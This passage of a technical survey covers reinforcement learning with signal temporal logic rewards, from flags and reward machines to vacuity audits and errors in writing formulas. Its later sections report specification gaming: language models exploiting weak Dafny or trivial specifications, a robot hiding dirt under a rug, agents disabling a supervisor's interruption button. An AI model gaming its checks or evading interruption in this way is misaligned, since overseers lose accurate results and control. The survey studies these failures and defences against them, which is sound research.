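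The number of states grows quickly with the length of the list, as it does with Jones and colleagues' histories of regions. Wang and colleagues store recent states in the same way to train agents that tolerate delays, and they need extra steps to cover the longest delay.

### Progress flags

Much of a stored history is irrelevant. To check "visit A in every five-step window", an agent only needs the number of steps since it was last in A. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) therefore replaces the stored history with one counter, called a flag, for each inner clause. The flag for an "eventually" clause jumps to 1 when the condition holds and then counts down to 0. The flag for an "always" clause climbs towards 1 while the condition holds and drops to 0 when it fails.

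A 36-cell grid with two regions and a five-step window gives 36 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 combinations of position and flags. With nine actions, Q-learning with flags has to estimate 11,664 values. The stored-state method has to estimate 8.1 million, even after leaving out histories the robot cannot produce. When the list needed three states, training took 6 minutes with flags and 21 with the stored-state method. When it needed five, training took 18 and 290 minutes, respectively. With six states, the stored-state program ran out of memory.

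The agents with flags satisfied the patrol formula 68% of the time with a two-step window and 84% with a five-step window. Aksaray and colleagues got 93.6% on the same formula as the 68% result, with the same rate of stray moves but a smaller grid and a fifth as many episodes. Flags record whether a condition held, not by how much, so the agent gets no credit for nearly meeting it. That may explain part of the gap. Venkataraman and colleagues leave the robustness score to future work.

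Their reward has the same problem with averaging over episodes. For an "always" formula, it in effect subtracts 1 for every moment at which the inner formula fails. An agent that fails at one moment in every episode therefore gets a higher average reward than an agent that succeeds in 80% of episodes and fails at ten moments in each of the others.

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses similar flags for an agent that must also keep a separate cost low. It still allows only two layers of temporal operators.

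### Reward machines

A reward machine extends the idea of a flag to whole tasks. It is a finite-state machine that tracks progress by changing state when certain events happen, and it gives reward according to its state. For "visit A, then B", it needs three states: not yet at A, been to A, and finished. The agent sees the machine's state along with its own, so it can tell which region to head for.

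In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, the designer specifies the reward machine and its rewards by hand, and short STL formulas trigger its state changes. The paper uses short formulas because the running score of a long one gives little information until the episode is nearly over.

One test extended cart-pole so that the cart had to keep the pole up while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The machine gave a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after the visit to A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents stayed on the left after visiting A, collecting 2 per step for a total of about 800, when about 3,000 was available. A second machine ended any episode in which the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row, and with it all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The formula in the second machine solved the problem,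 but the designer could write it only after recognising the bad behaviour.

In another test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. After training, agents with the machine finished the largest grid in 27 steps on average, while agents rewarded only for opening the door averaged 926. A hand-written bonus for picking up the key might have worked as well. No agent in the paper was trained on the raw robustness score.

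Bozkurt and colleagues instead build the machine from the formula, which they first translate into a timed automaton, a finite-state device with a clock. The agent chooses a branch of each "or" in the formula as an extra action, and the automaton splits at each "and" into copies that must all succeed. A copy that must check a deadline resets its clock, and the agent's state includes the list of clock readings.

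In the worked example, the agent must reach the region between 3 and 5 and, from then on, return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. Suppose the automaton has started checking for departures and the agent's next positions are 3.1, 5.0 and 3.8.

1. At 3.1, the agent is just inside. Because the method treats measurements as noisy, it counts as 60% inside and 40% outside. Half of the 40% goes on watching for later departures, and the other half, 20%, starts a clock to check that the agent returns in time.
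2. At 5.0, exactly on the edge, the clock reads 0.9. Half of the 20% counts as having returned, which leaves 10% waiting.
3. At 3.8, the agent is well inside, but the clock reads 1.2. The deadline has passed, so the waiting 10% moves to a failed state for good.

The agent loses a tenth of all its later reward even though it never left the region. The method encourages larger margins through this penalty, without using the robustness score.

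The guarantee for a return of 1 excludes tasks in which the agent cannot earn the full reward from the first step. In the example, the full reward is 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9, so an agent that earns the full reward at every step has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, and missing any of it lowers the return. In "visit A, then B", the agent earns nothing until it has finished, so no policy has a return of exactly 1 and the guarantee never applies. The experiments also use a single discount factor of 0.99 instead of the scheme in the theory, so the case for the method depends on its test results.

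Those tests cover five simulated environments: cart-pole and four robot arms or hands. In each, some part of the machine had to move to the right of 3 and then to the left of −3, while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required that part to return to the centre within 30 steps after each visit to either side. Bozkurt and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds. The rival agents received the formula's running score at every step, and their memory was either a list of the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

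Without the deadline, the agents with reward machines soon satisfied the formula almost every time. They outperformed the other agents in every environment except Fetch, one of the arm environments, where some of the others did about as well. Adding the deadline sharply lowered the other agents' success rates, but the agents with reward machines still succeeded all or nearly all of the time.

The two groups of agents differed in both memory and reward, and no agent was trained with both the automaton's memory and the robustness score as its reward, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered more. The agents trained on the robustness score also maximised a sum of running scores, and the policy that maximises this sum is not necessarily the best one for the formula.

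In a more informative comparison within the method, Bozkurt and colleagues trained agents on a version of the machine that treats every predicate as either true or false. These agents satisfied the formula about as often as those trained with the graded reward, though usually with smaller margins. On these tasks, an agent with a good record of its progress did not need a graded reward to succeed.

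### Subgoals with assigned times

In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan handle more deeply nested formulas by choosing in advance when the agent should reach each subgoal. If the agent must reach A and B within 160 steps, in either order, the program might assign A to step 35 and B to step 120, which leaves a sequence of subgoals. During training, the program tries many schedules and favours those for which the agent estimates a high future reward. The agent's state includes the time, the number of subgoals it has reached and flags for any rules it has broken.

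At each step, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 times its margin for the current subgoal. It also receives 20 for each subgoal it reaches, another 20 for completing them all without breaking a rule, and the robustness score at the end. Violations carry a penalty.

Meng, Chen and Fan tested parts of this reward on ten tasks for a simulated point moving in a plane, using seven random seeds.

| Memory | Reward terms | Success rate |
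|---|---|---|
| Time and flags | Score only | 11.7% |
| Time and flags | Score, violation | 46.9% |
| Time and flags | Score, violation, progress | 49.8% |
| Time and flags | Score, violation, distance | 84.6% |
| Time only | Score, violation, distance | 47.5% |
| None | Score, violation, distance | 11.4% |
| Full | All | 89.0% |

The distance term helped most. Adding the progress term to the score and violation terms raised success by only three points, well within the variation between seeds. Memory mattered as much as the distance term, since removing the flags and the time cut success from 84.6% to 11.4% with the same reward. Memory alone was not enough, though, as the agent rewarded only with the score also had the flags and the time.

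A simpler method used the agent's entire trajectory so far as its state and gave the robustness score as a single reward at the end. On the same system, it succeeded 84.1% of the time, against 87.5% for the full method in that comparison. But it had ten attempts from each starting position, and the evaluation kept the highest-scoring one, while the full method had one attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 17% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 84%. The score may therefore have trained this agent to a success rate per attempt only slightly above the 11.7%.

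The gap was wider on harder systems. The full method succeeded 86.5% of the time on a simulated quadrotor and 61.6% on Ant, a four-legged robot, where most of the alternatives stayed below 10%. Meng, Chen and Fan first trained a walking controller for Ant, so every method only had to choose where the robot should walk next.

These results weaken the claim that a formula removes the need for reward shaping. The distance, progress and violation terms are themselves reward shaping, and Meng, Chen and Fan set the weights of these terms by hand. The violation penalty is 3 for three of the systems, 3.5 for a wheeled robot and 1.5 for Ant.

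The weights can also encourage the agent to break rules. As the reward is written, the violation penalty recurs at every step after the violation, so a later violation brings a smaller total penalty. On the linear system, breaking a rule with five steps left brings a total penalty of 15, less than the reward of 20 for reaching another subgoal. An agent that cannot finish the task without a violation may therefore gain by crossing a forbidden region near the end.

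Deriving the reward from the formula saves work on each new task. The program reads the subgoals and forbidden regions from the formula and uses the same weights for all ten tasks in an environment, while a designer shaping rewards by hand would have to write new terms for each task. But the experiments do not include a hand-shaped reward, so they cannot show whether the terms derived from the formula work better than a designer's own.

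The method does not handle formulas that contain "or" or that put "eventually" inside "always". This rules out the patrol tasks that Aksaray and colleagues started with, in which the agent must keep returning to the same regions. Meng, Chen and Fan have tested the method with at most five assigned times.

### Rewards from a tube

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* also fixes the timing in advance, but it specifies where the agent should be at every moment. A separate program first computes a tube, a region of the state space that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For "visit A, then B", the tube passes through A and later through B, so the agent only needs to know its state and the time.

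If the tube is a moving ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

k × (r(t) − distance from the agent to c(t)),

where k is a weight that the designer picks. It is positive inside the tube and negative outside. For a box-shaped tube, the program calculates the margin in each dimension, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results. The paper describes this version too as penalising any state outside the tube, but a sum does not do that. With both weights at 1, an agent that is 0.5 outside in one dimension and 0.6 inside in another still earns 0.1.

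The tube must be computed before training starts, which took between about a second and a minute in the three case studies, while training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The tube also commits the agent to one way of doing the task. In the spacecraft study, the formula allows the craft to pass through either of two regions, but an agent rewarded for following a tube through one region gets no credit for using the other. If the tube moves faster than the craft can follow, the agent may fail at a task it could have done by another route.

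The paper shows example trajectories for a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a spacecraft, but no success rates or comparison with agents trained on the robustness score. The cart briefly left its tube during the two seconds when the formula required it to stay in a target region. Leaving the tube does not always violate the formula, but the guarantee no longer holds. According to the paper, the cart's ability to recover is an advantage over controllers that break down outside the tube, but leaving the tube could cause a collision where safety is critical.

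### The formula as specification and the score as reward

A specification has to separate success from failure, but a reward also has to guide the next actions of an agent that is still failing, and the raw score often does this badly. In the experiments with reward machines and assigned times, the formula still defines success, but the agent learns mainly from other rewards. These results are evidence against relying on the raw score for long tasks with several stages, not against writing the task as a formula. On Aksaray and colleagues' short patrol task, a reward based on the score did better than a true-or-false reward from the same formula.

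The drawback of separating the two roles is that a high total from distance and progress terms, unlike a positive robustness score, does not prove that a trajectory satisfies the formula. The designer has to run the trained agent and check its trajectories against the formula. This check can reveal a badly chosen weight because the weights are not part of the formula.

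## What audits of trained agents show about loopholes in formulas

An agent can satisfy every clause of a temporal-logic formula in a way the designer never intended. Few researchers have checked trained agents for this, and most of the evidence comes from related methods, not from agents trained on robustness scores. Early papers presented temporal-logic rewards as a remedy for reward hacking. Li and colleagues gave this as a reason for developing their language, and Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2020 that temporal logics had already "addressed" the problem. A formula does rule out some hacks; for example, a boat gains nothing by circling in a lagoon if the formula requires it to eventually finish the race.

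### Satisfying a rule by never triggering it

A rule of the form "if A then B" holds if A never happens, which engineers call vacuous satisfaction. Formal verification tools have been able to detect this for more than two decades. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), no equivalent check exists for the test suites that often decide whether an AI agent's work is complete.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, uses FrozenLake to illustrate the problem. In this game, an agent must cross a small grid without falling into a hole. The formula is "eventually reach the goal, always avoid holes, and always, if 'act' occurs, eventually 'reset'", where "act" and "reset" are marked squares. One eight-move route crosses "act" and later "reset", while another of the same length never touches "act". Both satisfy the formula and earn the same reward from the game, so they look the same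 on the usual measures.

Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid a rule's trigger. For example, a robot that must mop up its spills can satisfy the rule by never spilling anything. But a robot that must come within a minute when a customer calls can satisfy the rule by staying out of earshot, where it doesn't help customers. In both cases, nobody has seen what the agent does once the trigger occurs.

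A reward that depends only on whether the formula holds is the same for both routes, but the robustness score can be higher for avoidance. Suppose "act" means being within 1 m of a switch, "reset" means being within 0.3 m of a button, and the goal and hole clauses both score 0.8 on either route. At each moment, the rule's score is the larger of two numbers: the distance to the switch minus 1, and the best margin the agent will still achieve at the button. While the agent is at the switch, the first number is negative, so the rule's score is at most 0.3, which also limits the whole formula's score to 0.3. An agent that stays at least 3 m from the switch scores at least 2 on the rule and 0.8 overall.

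The score also rewards an avoiding agent for staying further from the switch. If it ignores the button and passes the switch at 1.1 m, it scores only 0.1. Each extra 10 cm of distance adds 0.1 until 1.8 m, where the other clauses start to set the score. Enlarging the button's zone to 0.8 m would let the resetting agent score 0.8 as well, so the size of a zone can determine whether an agent learns to reset.

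### Bacchiani's audit

To find out whether a clause mattered, Bacchiani replaces part of it with "false" and checks whether the same trajectory still satisfies the formula. Making "reset" impossible turns the rule into "never act". The avoiding route still passes, so "reset" did no work there. The other route fails, so it needed "reset". The vacuity of "reset" for a given policy is the share of successful trajectories that pass this test:

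V = 1 − P("reset" was needed, given that the formula holds).

V is undefined for a policy that never succeeds. Bacchiani compares V with the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently successful policy could have, which shows whether the environment forces the clause to be irrelevant. Bacchiani also compares V with the average vacuity of other trained policies that have almost the same satisfaction probability and task reward.

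The audit covers nine small environments and three rewards: the task's own reward, a reward given at the end if the formula holds, and that end reward plus extra reward for progress through the formula (potential-based shaping). Most experiments used 50 training runs per reward. Bacchiani sorts the results into six "regimes".

| Regime | Meaning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Matched excess | Equally successful agents differ in vacuity depending on the training reward | FrozenLake |
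| Invariance | The clause plays the same role under every reward compared | Taxi, OfficeWorld (hazard version), Water Tank |
| Attenuation | The clause's role varies between agents, but not consistently with the reward | OfficeWorld (delivery-order version) |
| Reward/satisfaction trade-off | The task's own reward and the formula favour different behaviour | Safe Interruptibility, Water Tank |
| Learnability or stability split | Some rewards fail to produce a satisfying agent, or do so unreliably | Two shielding grids, Absent Supervisor, Whisky-and-Gold |
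| Ablation hazard | Weakening the clause and retraining is not a valid test | 173 published specifications |

On FrozenLake, agents rewarded only at the end averaged 0.237 higher in vacuity than comparable agents, and agents with guidance averaged 0.165 lower. Each trained agent follows a single route on this fixed map, so its vacuity is either 0 or 1, and the counts below can be calculated from the published averages. The avoiding behaviour appeared in 44 of 50 agents rewarded at the end, 24 of 50 with guidance, and 28 of the 49 successful agents trained on the task's own reward.

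The end reward is the same for both routes, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. A plausible explanation is that an untrained agent that steps on "act" rarely finds "reset" by chance, so routes through "act" seldom earn a reward early in training. The result held when Bacchiani changed the size of the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, but it comes from one map. Of the 50 agents trained on the task's own reward, which does not depend on the formula, 49 still satisfied the formula. Satisfying a formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula shaped the agent's behaviour.

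In Taxi, a maintenance warning requires the agent to revisit a certain location. Every trained agent avoided the warning, so none showed that it would make the visit. In the hazard version of OfficeWorld, agents had a clear route around the decorations, so the rule against touching them was irrelevant. In Water Tank, the switching rules did apply to agents trained on the formula, because the tank's physics force the controller to switch modes. In the other version of OfficeWorld, agents could collect coffee and mail in either order. All of them succeeded, and each order was unused in about half of the runs, with no clear link to the reward.

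In the Safe Interruptibility task, agents must reach a goal without pressing a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting them. Of 50 agents trained on the task's own reward, 47 pressed the button. None of the agents trained on either formula-based reward did, although this limited their satisfaction probability to 50%, because an interrupted agent never reaches the goal. Without the formula's clause against pressing the button, pressing it would have raised the satisfaction probability.

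Guidance made a large difference on the shielding grids. On the smaller grid, all 28 runs with guidance produced an agent that satisfied the formula, while no run with either of the other two rewards did, even after a million episodes or more. On the larger grid, all 11 runs with guidance succeeded, and none succeeded without it. In Absent Supervisor, agents trained with guidance always satisfied the formula, while those trained without it did so in only half of their episodes. The difference was smaller in Whisky-and-Gold, where agents trained on the task's own reward were unreliable at first but recovered with longer training.

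### Why retraining without a clause may show nothing

Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause, retraining and comparing the agents can fail to show whether the clause influenced training. Suppose every trajectory that satisfies the strong formula also satisfies the weak one, and some policy satisfies the strong formula with probability 1. That policy then satisfies the weak formula with probability 1. A reward for satisfaction cannot exceed its value at probability 1, so the policy is optimal for both formulas. Retraining on the weak formula can therefore produce the same agent. If it produces a different one, the algorithm may just have found another equally good policy.

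Bacchiani trained agents on two incompatible FrozenLake formulas, one requiring "act" and the other forbidding it, to show that a valid test can detect an effect. All 50 agents in each group learned their group's formula, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. The statistical distance between the groups was 0.618, above the 0.026 threshold for differences that chance could produce.

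Bacchiani's survey of published specifications measured how often the simple weakening test can be used. It covered 149 formulas from DeepLTL, a method for training agents on many temporal-logic tasks, and 24 reward-machine tasks. These contain 4,526 places where a part could be weakened. In 3,482 of them, weakening the part gave the same result as weakening another part, so the test could not isolate either one. Only 631 places, or 14%, passed the automatic screening. Bacchiani trained no agents on these specifications, so the survey does not show how often agents satisfy them vacuously.

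All of the formula-based rewards in this audit depend on whether a formula is satisfied, and none is a robustness score. The vacuity test also works for robustness scores, because it needs only a formula and some trajectories. The theorem does not extend to them, because two policies that both satisfy a formula every time can have different average robustness scores. Retraining can still mislead. In the switch-and-button example, dropping the reset rule raises the resetting agent's score from 0.3 to 0.8 but leaves the avoiding agent's score at 0.8. Avoidance is among the best behaviours under both formulas, so retraining may again change nothing. The audit's environments were small enough to solve exactly. On a robot with continuous movements, auditors would have to estimate vacuity from sampled trajectories, and the lowest possible vacuity would be harder to find.

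### Language models and weak program specifications

Language models trained to write verified programs provide clearer evidence that agents exploit formal specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes training models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal specification. Average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the gain came from loopholes in the specifications. One specification for a packing puzzle required only that the answer be at least zero, and the model returned zero. Another contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

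The verifier was correct in these cases because the programs satisfied their specifications. Tan inspected outputs for only five tasks, so the share of the gain that came from loopholes is unknown. In a new training run without the weak, leaky and trivial tasks, reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new task set also excluded easy tasks and drew on a wider set of problems, so the lower reward doesn't isolate the effect of the loopholes.

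Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models on the reverse task, writing a specification for an existing program. A model can cheat at this by writing "ensures true", which every program satisfies. Their reward gives 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 for code that compiles, 0.30 for passing the verifier, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. Without a safeguard, an empty specification would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. They therefore give zero to trivial specifications and to any output that alters the program or inserts an assumption to get past the verifier. They say the zero reward is meant to stop models from settling on trivial answers, but they did not test training without it.

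### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Osei (2026) directly measured the gap between a stated and an intended objective in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot works on a 5 × 5 grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The stated objective is the number of cells that look clean to a cheap sensor, while the intended objective is the number of units of dirt delivered to the bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover the dirt with a rug.

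The agent trained on the sensor reading ended with 23 of a possible 24 clean-looking cells and delivered nothing. Osei then penalised covering dirt and still carrying it at the end of the episode. The new agent also ended with 23 clean-looking cells, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. The experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because Osei also lengthened training from 500 episodes to 800 and drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning.

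Osei also proves an exact relation for this grid:

gain in clean-looking cells = units delivered + units covered + units still carried at the end.

It holds because every unit that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in one of those three places. The reported figures for the second agent are 3 = 2 + 0 + 1. The paper states that this agent abandoned no dirt, but its numbers imply that the agent was still carrying one unit when time ran out. The figures for the first agent are inconsistent, because the paper reports a gain of 2 although the number of clean-looking cells rises from 20 to 23.

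This experiment used no temporal logic, but a formula based on the same sensor would have the same loophole. A robot that covers all four units would satisfy "eventually, every cell looks clean" with the same margin as one that delivers them. The score is correct for the formula, but the predicate is faulty because it checks only whether cells look clean.

### Documented cases involving robustness scores

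There are few documented cases of an agent earning a high STL robustness score through unwanted behaviour. The hovering agent used earlier to explain smoothing is a constructed example. The closest real case involves a planner, not a trained agent. In *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and a person. It started in a narrow gap between two obstacles, which limited the whole trajectory's score to 0.1. Once the robot was through the gap, extra distance from the person could not raise the score, and the planned path came within 0.13 m of the person. That figure is presumably measured from the edge of the half-metre zone around the person, because otherwise the plan would violate the formula.

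Ilyes and colleagues changed the score so that past moments count only as satisfied or violated, and margins matter only from the present onwards. The new plan stayed 0.79 m away. Masking caused the original behaviour, and it also affects trained agents.

Agents trained with reward machines have broken rules when their predicates relied on faulty perception. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, describe a simulated car that must not run a red light but cannot see the light while reversing. If a program replaces each uncertain predicate with its most likely value, and the light is red less than half the time, the program records no violation when the car reverses through it. In experiments reported in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), agents trained this way often reversed through red lights.

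The same paper tested a cleaning robot that could not see from the hallway whether three kitchen chores were already done. Each had a one-in-three chance of being done at the start. The program treated every time step as another independent chance, so after ten steps outside the kitchen, it estimated a 98% chance that each chore was done. Agents using this estimate often stayed outside. A model that estimated progress from the whole history avoided both failures. In these experiments, the agents' estimates of their progress were wrong, but the rewards came from the true state. If a designer computed the reward from the same faulty estimates, the agent would be rewarded for these behaviours.

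The most familiar kind of loophole is a missing clause. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 cases of agents satisfying an objective as written without achieving the intended result. In one, an agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. An agent could satisfy the formula "eventually, the bottom face is above a certain height" in the same way. To rule this out, the formula would also have to require the red block to be upright and lined up with the blue one.

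Few cases of agents exploiting loopholes have been reported for robustness scores, but that is weak evidence that the scores are safe. Many of the experiments measured success with the training formula or its score, which cannot reveal a loophole in that formula. They also used short formulas, simple simulators and predicates computed from the exact state, which leave less to exploit than a real robot with cameras does. The literature also doesn't record how many trained agents were checked and found not to exploit a loophole. Even ten independent audits of typical formulas that found no loopholes would be statistically compatible with one formula in four having one.

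More capable agents may also find loopholes that today's agents miss. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a strong algorithm can exploit a slight error that a weaker one would never find. Results from language models are consistent with this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every model they tested exploited its instructions at a noticeable rate in most of eight settings, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning substantially increased it.

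### Defences

Vacuity checks take little computation and can start before training. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a tool that checks for STL formulas that are impossible, always true, or partly redundant. It would flag "eventually, speed is above 100, or speed is above 80 within the next 10 seconds", because the part about 100 never affects the outcome. The paper also gives a test for individual trajectories. For each "if A then B", the tool works out when A could matter and reports any trajectory where A never occurs in that period.

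These checks find clauses that had no effect, but they miss any clause the designer forgot and don't test whether the predicates measure what they should. When a check finds an untested rule, Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the trigger to occur. This is usually better than adding "eventually act" to the formula, which would reward a robot for causing emergencies so it could respond to them.

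Added clauses and penalties work against loopholes already identified. Examples are the button clause in Safe Interruptibility, Osei's penalty on covering dirt, and the earlier cart-pole formula that stopped the cart from lingering on the left. For language models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that measures applied after training reduced the rate of exploitation but did not eliminate it.

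A hidden test measure can catch loopholes that nobody anticipated, provided it captures more of what the designer wants than the formula does. Huang and colleagues made their tests by running each program and altering its outputs, which a good specification should reject. They hid these tests from the model but used them to compute its reward. When they removed the tests from the reward of a small model, the share of wrong outputs its specifications rejected fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. When they instead removed the reward for passing the verifier, the share rose to 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning.

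A model can learn to target a test that contributes to its reward, so the designer also needs a measure that is not used in training. Huang and colleagues used the share of generated specifications that were provably at least as strong as a reference version. For their largest model, this share rose from 2.9% to 5.9%, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass the tests in its reward.

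## Studies of the mistakes people and language models make in writing formulas

Some loopholes arise because the person who wrote the formula misunderstood what it means. In experiments, readers have been bad at catching such mistakes, although people who recommend temporal logic often argue that formulas are readable enough for a careful reader to catch them before training. Language models now write formulas too, but in a test from May 2026, people judged only about half of the formulas written by the best systems correct. Hand-shaped rewards also contain many errors, and nobody appears to have measured which method produces more.

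### Reading formulas

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone except their own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that includes temporal logic. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a small grid. Each case paired a map with an STL formula for the blue team's plans, and the participant judged whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win. The possible answers were that the formula is valid, that no plan can satisfy it, or that some plan satisfies it and still loses.

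Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random would have averaged 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%, because half of the formulas were valid.

Participants made most of their mistakes on formulas that allowed a loss, which they misjudged more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A designer who reads a formula this way will miss the losing behaviour that a trained agent may find. Participants familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred formulas written in indented English, but they were not significantly more accurate with them.

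Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people judge formulas more accurately if they have to draw example trajectories. They asked 55 people to judge ten formulas each as "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to draw three winning trajectories before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory before answering "invalid". They were right 66% of the time, or 67% if a program rejected drawings that broke the formula, compared with 62% for people who drew nothing. The differences were not significant, but with only 13 to 15 people per group after exclusions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

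When no program checked the drawings, 34% of them violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy. When the formula was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied it, because they had found winning examples and missed the losing ones. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

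Both experiments used an unfamiliar game, a single session and mostly novices. Participants did not have to read a weighted reward in either one. The experiments show that formulas are hard to check, but a list of weights may be just as hard or harder.

### Writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people write formulas as well as how they read them. They began the project after hearing a roboticist explain linear temporal logic in a talk and make a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They collected typical errors from 90 students in a logic course, then tested three more groups on short questions about coloured lights or a toy locomotive. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

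| Group | Translating a formula into English | Translating English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

Writing formulas was about twice as error-prone as reading them. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Without it, a rule such as "if the red light is on, it is off at the next moment" applies only to the first moment of the trajectory.

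Researchers made subtler errors. In one question, they had to write a formula requiring the red light to be on at exactly one moment. A typical wrong answer was "eventually, red is on and, from the next moment, always off". A light that flashes ten times satisfies this, because only the last flash has to meet the condition. Greenman and colleagues found the same misunderstanding in a published robotics paper.

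Another common wrong answer was "(always red) until not red". Under the usual definition of "until", a light that is off at the start satisfies this formula, although Greenman and colleagues describe it as impossible to satisfy.

These error rates may overstate the problem in practice. Eighteen answers in the first group were correct under another reasonable reading of the English, and the participants had no program to test their formulas on examples.

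### Four kinds of error

Linear temporal logic has no time windows or numerical thresholds, so Greenman and colleagues could not study the mistakes people make in writing them. Signal temporal logic (STL) has both, so its formulas can contain all four kinds of error in the table.

| Error | Intended formula | Formula as written | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator or nesting | always (if a customer calls, then eventually within 60 s the robot is there) | if (always a customer calls), then eventually within 60 s the robot is there | A single moment without a call satisfies the formula |
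| Wrong time window | eventually within 1,800 s, at the goal | eventually within 30 s, at the goal | "Half an hour" becomes half a minute |
| Wrong threshold | always, altitude above 3,048 m | always, altitude above 10,000 m | The designer forgot to convert 10,000 feet to metres |
| Missing clause | eventually within 1 m of the goal, and always more than 2 m from the obstacle | eventually within 1 m of the goal | The agent may hit the obstacle |

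Errors that make a formula too strict, such as the window and threshold errors above, often show up in training because the agent keeps failing. It is more dangerous to make a formula too loose, because the agent gets a good score and nothing looks wrong.

Published papers about training on temporal logic contain such errors. In the toaster task of Li and colleagues, the robot's hand must always stay out of the regions around the table and the toaster. Under their own scoring rules, the score for this clause at each moment should be the smaller of the two margins, but the printed formula uses the larger. A hand 3 cm inside the toaster's region and 20 cm outside the table's should score −0.03, but the printed formula gives 0.20. This replaces "and" with "or", so the hand violates the clause only if it is in both regions at once. The code was probably correct, because the paper describes a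 training penalty that grew as the hand went deeper into the toaster's region.

Bozkurt and colleagues define a central region between −2 and 2, but their printed predicates require the position to be at least 2 and at most −2. With these predicates, no trajectory can satisfy their harder task, which includes returning to the centre. The experiments presumably used other predicates, because they report higher satisfaction rates for their agents than for agents trained by existing methods. The printed scoring rule for "and" also uses a maximum where it should use a minimum. Under that rule, the earlier trajectory that reached the goal but passed too close to the obstacle would score 0.6 instead of −0.5.

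These misprints show that specialists can overlook a mistake in a one-line formula. They do not cast doubt on the experiments, and there are too few of them to show how common such errors are.

### Errors in hand-shaped rewards

Experts also make mistakes when they write rewards by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed reinforcement-learning practitioners designing rewards for a simple task. The practitioners typically judged how good each state and action was on its own. But an agent maximises its total reward, so a reward that looks sensible at every step can still favour the wrong behaviour. For example, suppose an episode can last 100 steps, and a designer gives 1 point for each step near the goal and 10 points for reaching it, which ends the episode. The agent then earns far more by waiting beside the goal than by reaching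 it. Booth, Knox and colleagues also found that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm, so that it works worse with another.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. One check is whether the reward ranks a few basic trajectories sensibly, for example by scoring a car that stays parked above one that crashes.

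The error rates from these studies of rewards cannot be compared with those for formulas, because Greenman and colleagues counted wrong answers to short puzzles with known solutions, while Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for any flaw in complete reward functions for a difficult task. A fair experiment would give similar people the same tasks, ask half the people to write formulas and the other half to write reward functions, and test the resulting agents with a measure that neither group had seen.

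A formula's meaning does not depend on weights, so a program can check whether a person's formula is equivalent to a correct answer.

### Translation by language models

People who struggle to write formulas could describe the task in plain language and have a program translate it. DeepSTL (2022) was a translation network trained from scratch on English sentences generated by a grammar. NL2TL (2023) used a language model and replaced the task's details with placeholders. In tests reported in *GinSign* (2025), NL2TL got the logical structure right 95–99% of the time. When each placeholder also had to refer to the right object or action in the system, accuracy fell to 46–60%.

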